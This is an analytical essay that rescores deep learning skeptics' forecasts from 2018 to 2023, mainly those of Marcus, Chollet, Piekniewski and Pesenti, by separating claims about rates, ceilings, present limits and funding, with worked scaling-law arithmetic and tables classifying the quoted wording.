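# Were Deep Learning Skeptics of 2018–2023 Forecasting a Slowdown or a Limit? Rescoring What They Said

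## The dispute, and the difference between a rate and a ceiling

Deep learning builds computer programs from artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, so nobody writes the program's rules by hand. Deep learning became the dominant method for speech and image recognition in the 2010s, and today's chatbots and software agents are built with it.

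A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers measure its mistakes with a quantity called loss (more loosely, error), which is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

Scaling means giving such a model more parameters, more text and more computing power, or "compute". Pure scaling means doing only that to an existing design. The idea that it might be enough was unfashionable until May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor and had much the same design. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern recalls having expected the gains to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but they had not tailed off in GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

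Skeptics were issuing warnings about deep learning before GPT-3. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full breadth of human ability). In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". AI systems improved quickly after both, and people began to disagree about what the warnings had meant. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, lists the 2022 essay as the first of several announcements that progress had stalled. But Marcus told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI".

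Lovely reads the essay as a forecast about speed, so fast progress counts against it. Marcus reads it as a claim about how far one method can go, and fast progress along the way does little to settle that. Opponents have called Marcus's reading goalpost-moving, which means changing the test for a forecast after seeing how the original test is turning out. Whether the charge is fair depends partly on the essay's original wording and partly on logic that applies to any forecast of this type.

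### Four kinds of claim

A single paragraph can contain several claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others. This dispute involves four kinds of claim. The examples are invented.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate claim | Progress on some measure will slow within some period. | "The best score on this image test will rise less in 2019–2021 than it did in 2017–2019." |
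| Ceiling claim | A named method will not get past a named level, however long anyone pursues it, unless someone adds something new. | "A network trained only on text will never translate contracts as accurately as a professional, at any size, unless its builders give it explicit rules of grammar." |
| Present-limit claim | Current systems cannot do something. No forecast comes with it. | "No chatbot on sale today can reliably multiply two six-digit numbers." |
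| Funding claim | Money for AI, or interest in it, will fall. A sharp and lasting fall is an AI winter. | "Investors will put half as much into AI start-ups in 2021 as they did in 2019." |

A present-limit claim is true or false on the day its author makes it. It is not a prediction about next year, although readers easily take "cannot" to mean "will not be able to", and authors sometimes encourage that reading.

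Funding claims differ from the others because investors can lose patience with a technology that is still improving. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, dates his financial warnings to August 2023 and grants that the models may be getting better, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. A collapse in investment would confirm those warnings whatever the models could do by then, but neither a collapse nor a boom would show whether pure scaling has a ceiling.

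Rate claims and ceiling claims are the pair that people confuse most, and the relation between them is less obvious than it looks.

### What a ceiling implies about speed

Picture a graph with years along the bottom and some test score up the side. A common shape for a technology is the S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling-off under a ceiling. In the simplest version, with score *y* and ceiling *K*, the speed of progress is

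speed = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

where *r* is a constant. Take *r* = 0.5 and two methods that both score 10 today, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. The first is gaining 4.5 points a year and the second 4.95. The ultimate reach of the two methods differs tenfold and their present speed by about a tenth, which ordinary noise in the scores could easily hide. The difference shows up late. At a score of 80 the first method has slowed to 8 points a year, while the second is gaining almost 37.

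The same formula implies that the score rises fastest when it is exactly half the ceiling. On the first curve, the largest yearly gain comes at 50 out of 100, so a record year is compatible with a ceiling only twice the current score.

Progress can slow without ever reaching a ceiling. Suppose a score rises by 10 points each time the elapsed time doubles: 10 in year 2, 20 in year 4, 30 in year 8, 40 in year 16. Progress keeps slowing, yet the score eventually passes any level, reaching 100 in year 1,024. A forecaster who had predicted a slowdown would be right, but one who had predicted a ceiling at 100 would be wrong. Still, a slowdown this severe has the same practical effect as a ceiling, because nobody alive at the start would see the score reach 100. Gwern allowed for both possibilities when writing about GPT-3, noting that scaling had reached neither a point where gains effectively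 halt nor one where further gains require infeasible increases in resources.

A ceiling also limits the rate of progress, and a closer ceiling limits it more. If a method scores *x* and can never pass *K*, its average gain over the next *T* years cannot exceed (*K* − *x*)/*T* points a year. Suppose a method scores 88 and has lately been gaining 10 points a year. A ceiling of 300 caps its average gain over the next two years at 106 points a year, and nobody expects it to improve faster than that. A ceiling of 90 caps the gain at one point a year, so anyone who claims that ceiling is forecasting a drastic slowdown, even if they don't call it one.

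A claim that there is a ceiling, without a date for reaching it, implies nothing about the current rate of progress, but a claim that the ceiling is close or already reached implies a slowdown. If no slowdown follows, the second claim is false. The first could still be true, because only a method that passes the named level can refute it. An author who originally wrote that the ceiling was close and later defends only its existence has given up part of the forecast, and a fair scorer would record that.

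There is a complication, and I think it matters more than the algebra.

A ceiling claim is about one named method, but people measure the progress of the whole field. If laboratories add something new before the old method reaches its ceiling, the field's scores can pass that ceiling without slowing. Even a close ceiling therefore implies a slowdown only in what the method achieves unaided, and whether rising scores count against the claim depends largely on what counts as "something new".

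*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a problem. It describes each training run with an S-curve that has separate numbers for the ceiling and for how efficiently the run climbs toward it. Many popular adjustments changed mainly the efficiency. But carrying out one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61, and few people would call that change a new idea. A forecaster who wants credit for predicting a ceiling therefore has to say beforehand which changes would void the prediction.

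### Why "wall" invites both readings

The word "wall" in the title of the 2022 essay can suggest a sudden loss of speed, as when a car hits one, or a limit on distance, as when the wall of a room limits how far someone can walk without slowing them down before they reach it. "Is hitting" places the collision in the present. Taken alone, the title therefore implies that progress has reached its ceiling and is slowing now, whatever the essay's argument was about.

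"Diminishing returns" has the same problem. In the Communications of the ACM interview, the interviewer remarked that several people in the field now saw language models reaching a period of diminishing returns. Marcus replied that he had coined the phrase in the 2022 essay, which he described as an argument that scaling would not reach AGI. He thus answered a remark about returns with an argument about a ceiling. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the returns are on a unit of compute or a year of work.

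### Diminishing returns with steady progress

The clearest case of the difference comes from the scaling laws, which are observed formulas linking a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, when they divided compute well between model size and data, error followed a power law:

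error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold cuts error by about 11%, because it multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the error takes twenty doublings of compute, a factor of about a million. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that power laws mean "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

If compute grows fourfold every year, each year multiplies error by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933, a cut of about 7%. Suppose error starts at 3.00 with one unit of compute. The first year adds 3 units and lowers the error to 2.80. The fifth year adds 768 units and lowers it from 2.27 to 2.12. On average, a unit added in the fifth year reduces error by roughly 1/340 as much as one added in the first. Progress per year is therefore steady, even though the return on each added unit of compute falls sharply.

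Toby Ord draws this contrast in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), calling AI progress impressive as a function of time but unimpressive as a function of resources. By his figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it. He adds that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Counting that as extra compute raises yearly compute growth from fourfold to twelvefold, and the yearly cut in error from 7% to about 12%. These algorithmic gains belong in a forecast about the field but not in one about pure scaling.

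The steadiness depends entirely on the growth of compute. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Under the 2020 law, fivefold growth would give a yearly cut in loss of nearly 8%. But Epoch AI also argues that the leading laboratories have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it, and that this can last only a few more years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that pace, the yearly cut would drop to about 4.5%. That would be a slowdown, even though the formula contains no ceiling. It is also the main way a funding claim, if it came true, could make a rate claim come true as well.

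All these percentages refer to error in predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues left open how far lower error would improve performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in prediction might hide abrupt changes in performance on those tasks.

### How later work revised the 2020 law

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) superseded the 2020 law's advice on how to use additional compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, trained on four times the data with the same compute budget. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

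In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to two choices in the 2020 study. It left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and it used small models, in which those parameters are a large share of the total. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). According to Pearce and Song, Porian and colleagues also found problems with the training settings for the smaller models.

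The more important revision for the question of rates and ceilings is that Hoffmann and colleagues wrote error as a fixed floor plus two parts that shrink as the model and the data grow. The floor stands for the unpredictability of language, since no model can predict with certainty what a writer will put next. Pearce and Song give its value as 1.69 on the original fit and 1.82 on a re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). On the re-analysed figures, the part of the error above the floor falls with compute at an exponent of 0.178, much faster than Kaplan's 0.05.

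The table shows what each formula predicts from the same starting error if compute grows fourfold a year. The comparison is only an illustration, because the two teams used different text and counted compute differently.

| Year | Compute | Error, 2020 law | Error, law with a floor of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.44 | 2.38 |
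| 4 | 256 | 2.27 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1.50 | 1.92 |

For five years the columns stay within a few hundredths of each other, although only one has a floor that error cannot go below at any scale. By year ten the gap is wider, and the 2020 law gives an error below that floor. In the last column, total error falls by 8.6% in the first year and by 1.4% in the tenth, which looks like a slowdown, but the part above the floor falls by 22% every year. A claim about the rate that doesn't name its measure could therefore be true or false on the same data.

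Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends they had found "must eventually level off", and estimated that their law would break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for 24 hours.) They estimated how much compute would reach the limit but not when, which depends on how fast compute grows. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by Gwern's account, so at fourfold annual growth the largest models would pass the central estimate within nine months and the top of the range in about two and a half years. But the estimate depended on the slow growth of data in the 2020 recipe, which no longer applied once Hoffmann and colleagues advised growing data as fast as the model.

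OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error by fitting a formula with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. Still, nobody has a settled explanation of why error follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), and without one there is no guarantee that a fitted curve will hold beyond the data it was fitted to.

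A ceiling is harder to estimate from past results than a rate. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of a long reinforcement-learning run, and it predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out some of the earliest points lowered the prediction to 0.74. The run levelled off near 0.65, as their S-curve had predicted from the same early data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a curve that has a plateau with one that rises forever, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. They then continued two training runs to almost twice the compute. Results for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a limit, while results for the model trained on mathematics and code bent towards the plateau.

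## What the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 said

The early warnings about deep learning came in a long paper, some blog posts, a few tweets and an interview. Unlike fitted curves, which come with numbers, hardly any of these warnings named a score that deep learning would never reach or a year in which progress would slow. Scoring them requires rules for reading the sentences, because the same sentence can look like a hit or a miss depending on which of its words the scorer takes into account.

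### How to sort an old forecast

1. Find the earliest full text and its date.
2. Set the title or headline aside and read the body first. Editors often write headlines, and authors choose titles to draw readers in.
3. For each claim in the body, mark the tense, the hedges ("may", "probably"), the subject (all of AI, deep learning, or one application), any condition ("if", "unless") and any date.
4. Assign each claim one or more of the four kinds: rate, ceiling, present limit or funding. Then go back to the title and note whether it is stronger than the body.

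The earliest text of a forecast matters because later copies can differ. In May 2018 the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski predicted an AI winter in a blog post, which the technology site VentureBeat republished. The original post referred to the "outrageous claims" of Andrew Ng, a well-known promoter of deep learning. In VentureBeat's version, *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), "outrageous" becomes "grand", and the text adds that a famous image-recognition challenge was solved between 2012 and 2017. Neither change affects the forecast, but a scorer who started from the republished version would take both for Piekniewski's original wording.

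Two careful readers can follow these steps and still disagree. One may take "may well" to mean better than even odds, while the other reads it as mere caution. Authors also switch between "AI", "deep learning" and "current deep learning" within a page, and a claim about current techniques is much easier to defend than one about deep learning in any form. When both readings fit the surrounding text, the fair course is to record and score both. The author's later explanations should not count at this stage, since by then the author knew more about how things were turning out.

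### Marcus on deep learning's limits

Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) came out on 2 January 2018, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). The word "wall" first appears in the heading of the opening section, which is a question, and then in the answer, that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The claim is about deep learning, not AI. "Approaching" implies that the wall is near, but Marcus gives no date.

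The surrounding text mostly supports reading the wall as a limit rather than a slowdown. Marcus added that he had anticipated the wall in 2012. The passage from his 2012 article quoted at the end of the paper lists things that deep learning could not do or could do only with difficulty, such as representing cause and effect or acquiring the idea of a sibling, and does not mention speed. He also noted that the closing chapters of François Chollet's 2017 textbook make similar points about what networks can learn. However, the paper opens with a remark by Chollet about diminishing returns, which suggests a slowdown. It is fair to record the wall sentence as a hedged claim that a limit is close. That claim implies a slowdown in what deep learning achieves unaided, but gives no date by which anyone should have seen it.

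Much of the paper is a list of ten limits, which Marcus introduced as challenges for "current deep learning systems". Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", such as the claims that deep learning thus far is data hungry and thus far has struggled with open-ended inference. The exception is the eighth, that deep learning presumes a largely stable world. His evidence also concerns the systems of the time. He cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang in which inserting distracting sentences into passages cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models from 75% to 36%. These are present-limit claims, so a later model that ignored the distracting sentences would not make them wrong.

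The forecast comes in the discussion after the list. Marcus described an experiment from 1997 in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 15 (1111), a network would return 14 (1110), because no training example had required a 1 in the last place. Adding units or layers didn't help. He saw the same failure to generalise beyond the training examples in the much larger networks of 2017. He wrote that there was "as yet" no general solution within deep learning, and gave this as the main reason to look for "different kinds of solutions" on the way to general intelligence.

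That is a ceiling claim in which the method is deep learning, the level is general intelligence, and the exception is the addition of other techniques. But "as yet" leaves open the possibility that deep learning researchers will find the solution themselves. Marcus also conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique, so his ceiling applies when data is finite, and its height depends on how much data people can collect. The exception is also broad. He suggested four directions: unsupervised learning, hybrids with symbolic AI (programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules), ideas from psychology, and harder test problems. He pointed out that the first of these, unsupervised learning, is compatible with deep learning.

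It seems right to apply Marcus's claim to language models too, though this is a harder question. His conclusion is about deep learning in general, and he had considered training of the same kind. His paper discusses systems that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a video, and he judged that this would not in itself solve the problems on his list. Language models also learn without labels, by predicting the next token. Synced reported that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, suggested Marcus might have confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label every training example. In a footnote, Marcus also excluded uses of deep learning other than classification, including models that generate images, from the scope of his article. A lenient reader could therefore excuse him from anything language models did later.

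He also warned about money in a section on hype. Chatbots had already disappointed, he wrote, and if driverless cars did too, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding". This is a conditional, hedged claim about funding for all of AI, and it doesn't depend on the wall.

Marcus came closest to forecasting a slowdown of the whole field when he said his largest fear was that researchers would keep refining one limited class of models and neglect riskier work. He expected AI to "advance, greatly" if they pushed beyond perceptual classification. Four days after the paper came out, Synced asked whether deep learning was "hitting a wall as argued in Marcus' paper", leaving out his hedges "may well" and "approaching".

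### Chollet on vision and speech

Marcus's paper opens with a remark made on 18 December 2017 by Chollet, who worked at Google and had written Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Chollet wrote that for most of the problems where deep learning had brought transformational gains, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". This is a claim about the rate of progress in specific fields over a specific period, and its only hedge is "most". Anyone can check it by comparing error rates in image and speech recognition before and after 2016.

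Chollet's claim is only partly a forecast. "We've entered" refers to something that had already happened, and "territory" only suggests that it would continue. A strict scorer would test the claim on 2016 and 2017 alone, while a looser one would include the next year or two. Chollet also didn't say which input had diminishing returns. If he meant computing power or effort rather than time, he wasn't making a claim about the rate of progress.

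Chollet was clearer in a tweet that Piekniewski (2018) quoted the following October in *AI winter*. He estimated that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, yet he saw the rate of progress as "the slowest in 5 years". This claim is plainly about speed, but it covers deep learning in general rather than vision and speech, so it counts as a separate claim and cannot show what he meant by the earlier one.

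Even the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had agreed at a conference in Montreal in October 2017 that research on it was no longer advancing quickly, according to Synced.

Chollet had also claimed that deep learning had a ceiling, and his claim was far stronger than Marcus's. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a Keras blog post dated May 2017, he wrote that deep learning models could not manage anything requiring reasoning, long-term planning or algorithm-like handling of data, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He reasoned from the fact that a network computes a chain of smooth geometric transformations from inputs to outputs. For most tasks, he argued, either no network of practical size would work or training could not find one that would, and adding more layers and data would ease the problem only superficially.

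Chollet gave a testable example. Suppose someone collected hundreds of thousands or even millions of product descriptions written by managers, along with the code engineers wrote to meet them. Even with this data, Chollet wrote, you could not train a deep learning model to read a description and generate the code. He proposed moving to models that resemble computer programs more than geometric transformations. His phrase "no matter how much data" rules out scaling as a solution. A lenient scorer might still limit the claim to the methods of the time, because one sentence refers to "current deep learning techniques", but that reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier phrase.

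Chollet's two claims of 2017 are independent. Progress in image recognition could have sped up again in 2018 without any model learning to write software from a description, and the reverse was also possible.

### Piekniewski's AI winter

In *AI winter is well on its way*, published on 28 May 2018, Piekniewski (2018) made an argument about computing power, criticised self-driving cars and predicted a collapse. His argument about computing power used a graph from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which estimated how much compute had gone into training well-known AI systems. AlexNet was the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's program for the board game Go. According to Carey's (2018) summary in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between the two systems, doubling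 every 3.5 months.

Piekniewski took OpenAI's graph, which was meant to show how well deep learning scales, as evidence that it scales poorly. As he read it, image classifiers had stopped improving much at no more than 100 times AlexNet's compute. The systems that used the most compute played games, where a simulator can generate as much training data as needed. He concluded that "we can't just scale up AlexNet" and get proportionately better results. In his view, engineers had to redesign the network each time, and extra compute helped little without at least ten times as much data, which was in practice unavailable outside simulated games.

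This is a claim that pure scaling has a ceiling in image classification, unless it is joined by more data or a new design. Piekniewski barely discussed language, except to complain that Google's translation service was still poor, though arguably better than before. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. The graph measures compute but not ability, so the comparison between the two was Piekniewski's own. He also wrote that ImageNet, the standard image test, was "effectively solved". Scores on a solved test level off whatever the method, because the test has a maximum score, so such a plateau can't show that the method has a limit.

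On self-driving cars he mostly made present-limit claims. He said Tesla's Autopilot could not stop at an intersection, recognise a traffic light or get through a roundabout. From these failures, and from a crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, he drew a broader ceiling claim, that "a different paradigm is needed". He proposed a system that learns by predicting everything it is about to perceive, along with its own actions.

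Piekniewski compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. He had no idea how deep the winter would be or what would follow it, but he was "fairly positive it is coming, perhaps sooner rather than later". He gave no date, so no year without a winter could prove him wrong. His title, which calls the winter "well on its way", is stronger than anything in the paragraph making this comparison, though it fits his description of signs already visible.

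In the post, he predicted "a huge decline in deep learning", and probably in AI, without specifying whether money, interest or research results would fall. Nine days later, in *AI winter addendum* (2018), he settled on money. He argued that a winter depended on how much people had invested and what return they expected, and would come if reality fell short. The largest investments were in autonomous vehicles, the application he thought least likely to materialise. He wrote that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI, as would each AI start-up that quietly folded. Taken literally, ten such events would leave about one investor in a thousand. It is safer to read the halving as emphasis, which leaves the forecast without a number.

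On 29 October 2018, Piekniewski summarized his May forecast as a prediction that the hype was cracking, particularly around autonomous vehicles, and that an AI winter would follow. This summary is accurate but omits the May post's argument about scaling, which leaves almost entirely a claim about funding. He added that some readers had wrongly taken him to predict that the hype was declining, when he had written that everything still looked fine on the surface. He did open the May post that way, but the readers' interpretation was partly understandable, because he also wrote there that sentiment had "quite considerably declined", citing a drop in Ng's tweets from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018, and that interest within companies such as Google and Facebook seemed to be winding down.

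In the same follow-up he noted that NIPS, the field's biggest conference, had sold out within minutes. He argued that this did not contradict his forecast, because hype lags behind reality. That may be true of bubbles, but it means that high and low enthusiasm both fit the forecast, and he named no observation that would count against it. He now thought the bubble would take "a while" to deflate, which sounds slightly later than "sooner rather than later". In May 2019 he wrote in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* that the bubble was bursting and that nothing had changed his mind.

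The October post also contains a good example of a present-limit claim. Piekniewski mentioned that Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that AI programs had long failed to beat, remained unsolved. Three days later he added a note to the page that OpenAI had apparently solved it. He had qualified the original remark with "last time I checked", and he left both the remark and the note on the page with their dates.

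Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that deep learning had slowed in recent years "according to critics like AI researcher Filip Piekniewski". This emphasis on the pace of progress has some basis in his May post, which called recent papers less "revolutionary" and more "evolutionary", but he offered the slowdown as a sign of the AI winter he was predicting.

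### Pesenti on the cost of scaling

Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president of AI, did not oppose deep learning. He used the same OpenAI study as Piekniewski but drew a different conclusion from it. The study's doubling every 3.5 months is nearly elevenfold growth a year, which Pesenti rounded to ten. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019) reports that he told a conference in July 2019 that more compute still brought gains but that "it will go slower", because nobody could keep up tenfold growth every year. Companies such as Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment.

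This is the period's plainest wording about a slowdown. It is in the future tense, with "I think" as the only hedge, and gives a reason but no date. "It" could refer to the growth of compute or to the gains from compute. Pesenti was explaining how the gains depend on compute, so a slowdown in one would also slow the other unless something else compensated. He thought better software might. Facebook had just announced Pluribus, a poker program whose training used $150 worth of cloud computing.

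The better-known version is Pesenti's interview with the magazine Wired in December 2019, which the site Changelog shared under the heading *Facebook's AI chief says the field will soon ‘hit the wall’*. According to Fudzilla's *AI about to hit a wall* (2019), he said that we would hit the wall "at some point", and then that "in many ways we already have". A scorer who relied on "soon" would be testing the headline rather than Pesenti's reported words, which contain a vaguer forecast and a statement about the present.

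Pesenti based his forecast on cost. "Clearly the rate of progress is not sustainable," he said. He said the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment at the time might cost seven figures, but the cost would not reach nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* quotes the same figures.

Pesenti gave no date, but these figures imply one. At tenfold growth a year, a seven-figure cost becomes a nine-figure cost in two years and a ten-figure cost in three. Anyone who thinks it will never reach nine figures must therefore expect the growth in spending to slow before the end of 2021. The limit on cost is also a forecast, and an unusually easy one to check, but it doesn't fit any of the four kinds. It isn't a funding claim, because Pesenti expected budgets to stop multiplying, not to fall. It doesn't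 predict a ceiling on deep learning either, because he said in the same interview that deep learning tends to behave better and solve broader tasks when people scale it up.

He also said that "the field is still progressing fast", so "in many ways we already have" can't mean that progress had stopped, though the rate could still have been unsustainable. By the wall he meant the limit of affordable scaling, which by his account most areas were getting close to but not all had reached. His remedy was to get more out of the compute available. Separately, he granted that current systems lacked common sense and were closer to pattern matching than to robust understanding, which is a claim about present limits.

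Readers of the coverage could find almost any of the four kinds of forecast in it. The headline in Mic is about AI development "starting to slow down", but the writer later suggests that AI "may be reaching its ceiling". Changelog asks whether this was the beginning of the end for the hype cycle.

### The wordings and their kinds

| Author and date | Wording | Hedge, condition or date | Kind of claim |
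|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, May 2017 | Reasoning is out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them" | Exception for program-like models; no date | Ceiling |
| Chollet, December 2017 | "diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017" | "Most" problems; vision and speech; dated | Rate |
| Marcus, January 2018 | "may well be approaching a wall" | "May well"; no date | Ceiling, said to be close; implies a rate claim |
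| Marcus, January 2018 | Ten limits, nine of them "thus far" | Current systems only | Present limit |
| Marcus, January 2018 | General intelligence needs "different kinds of solutions" | "As yet"; finite data; exception for added techniques | Ceiling |
| Marcus, January 2018 | "could be in for a sharp downturn" | If driverless cars disappoint; no date | Funding |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | "we can't just scale up AlexNet" | Image classification; exception for new designs or far more data | Ceiling on pure scaling |
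| Piekniewski, May 2018 | "a different paradigm is needed" | No date | Ceiling |
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | "fairly positive it is coming, perhaps sooner rather than later" | Timing "impossible to tell precisely" | Funding, made explicit in June 2018 |
| Chollet, by October 2018 | "the slowest in 5 years" | "As I see it"; looks back, not forward | Rate |
| Pesenti, July 2019 | "it will go slower" | "I think"; no date | Rate |
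| Pesenti, December 2019 | "the rate of progress is not sustainable" | "At some point"; cost figures imply slower growth in spending before the end of 2021 | Rate |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | "the field is still progressing fast" | Present tense | None; describes the current rate |

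## What the forecasts of 2020 to 2023 said

The warnings of 2018 and 2019 were mostly about recognising images, playing games and driving cars. After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, skeptics wrote mostly about language models. They were also more specific about which method they doubted, such as pure scaling, training on text alone, or producing an answer one token at a time. This makes their forecasts easier to sort by the same steps as before, but a narrowly worded claim may not cover a new model, in which case the model can't refute it.

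Marcus had already made a ceiling claim about pure scaling in February 2020, when he wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger training corpora (collections of data) "is like waiting for a miracle". When he quoted the sentence in 2022 in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, he added "language" in square brackets before "training corpora", which narrows the claim to models that learn from text.

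Later in 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), grouped GPT-3's mistakes under headings such as physical reasoning and social reasoning. These were present-limit claims. Nearly two years later, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that newer models had fixed some of the specific examples but maintained that the general problems remained. He thus extended the claim to the models of 2022 but still made no forecast.

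### The 2022 essay, part by part

*Nautilus* magazine published Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* on 10 March 2022. The essay is about 5,000 words long, and the table shows roughly how much space each part takes up.

| Part of the essay | Words | Share | Main kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 6 | 0.1% | Fits a rate or a ceiling |
| Failures of existing systems | 1,300 | 26% | Present limit |
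| Scaling | 410 | 8% | Mixed |
| Two sentences on slowing, within the scaling part | 60 | 1% | Rate |
| Symbols and hybrid systems | 3,300 | 66% | Ceiling |

The title is in the present tense and has no hedge. The essay does not use the word "wall" again, so a scorer has to infer from the rest of the text what kind of wall Marcus meant.

Marcus began with deep learning's failures. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. He described a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the road. He and Davis had also given GPT-3 a story about someone who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus concluded that GPT-3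 could not "reason about the most basic everyday phenomena", which is a present-limit claim.

The slowdown claim is in the passage on scaling, where Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and perhaps approaching diminishing returns. "May" and "perhaps" are hedges, but "already" dates the claim roughly to early 2022. I would record it as a hedged rate claim. A stricter reader could take "scaling limits" to mean a nearby ceiling, but that would also imply a slowdown in what scaling achieves on its own. Both readings concern the returns from increasing size rather than the rate of progress over time.

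<br>

Marcus described the scaling laws as observations that "might not hold forever" and compared them to Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips that had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier. The comparison suggests a slowdown, but no result could prove a claim of "might not" wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had gone further and said they expected the trends to level off.

As evidence, Marcus cited DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, and reported that scaling was starting to falter on some measures, namely toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper which, by his account, found that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. Comparisons between small and large models can support a claim about diminishing returns on size, but not a claim that the field was improving less in 2022 than in 2020. Marcus also wrote only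 of "some measures", so larger models could have kept improving on others.

He also argued that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. This objection is not about speed, because if he was right, prediction error could keep falling on schedule for decades without producing the kind of AI he had in mind.

Two-thirds of the essay is about what he thought was missing. He argued that deep learning often fails on unfamiliar cases, while rules for manipulating symbols apply to any case, just as a word processor can copy text from any document to any other. His main example was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries 3 to 1.

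Marcus drew two ceiling claims from this. One is that the field is "very likely going to need to revisit" symbols. The other is unhedged: "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own". This second claim is about reaching general AI that people can rely on, and it applies to symbols as much as to deep learning. It exempts any system that combines approaches. Marcus counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it used a symbolic search through possible moves alongside its neural networks, and he also counted AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A scorer therefore can't require a return to hand-written rules before counting him as right.

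He ended by writing that he felt "some optimism about AI" for the first time in 40 years, because hybrid research was gaining momentum. He was almost certainly not predicting that the whole field would stall.

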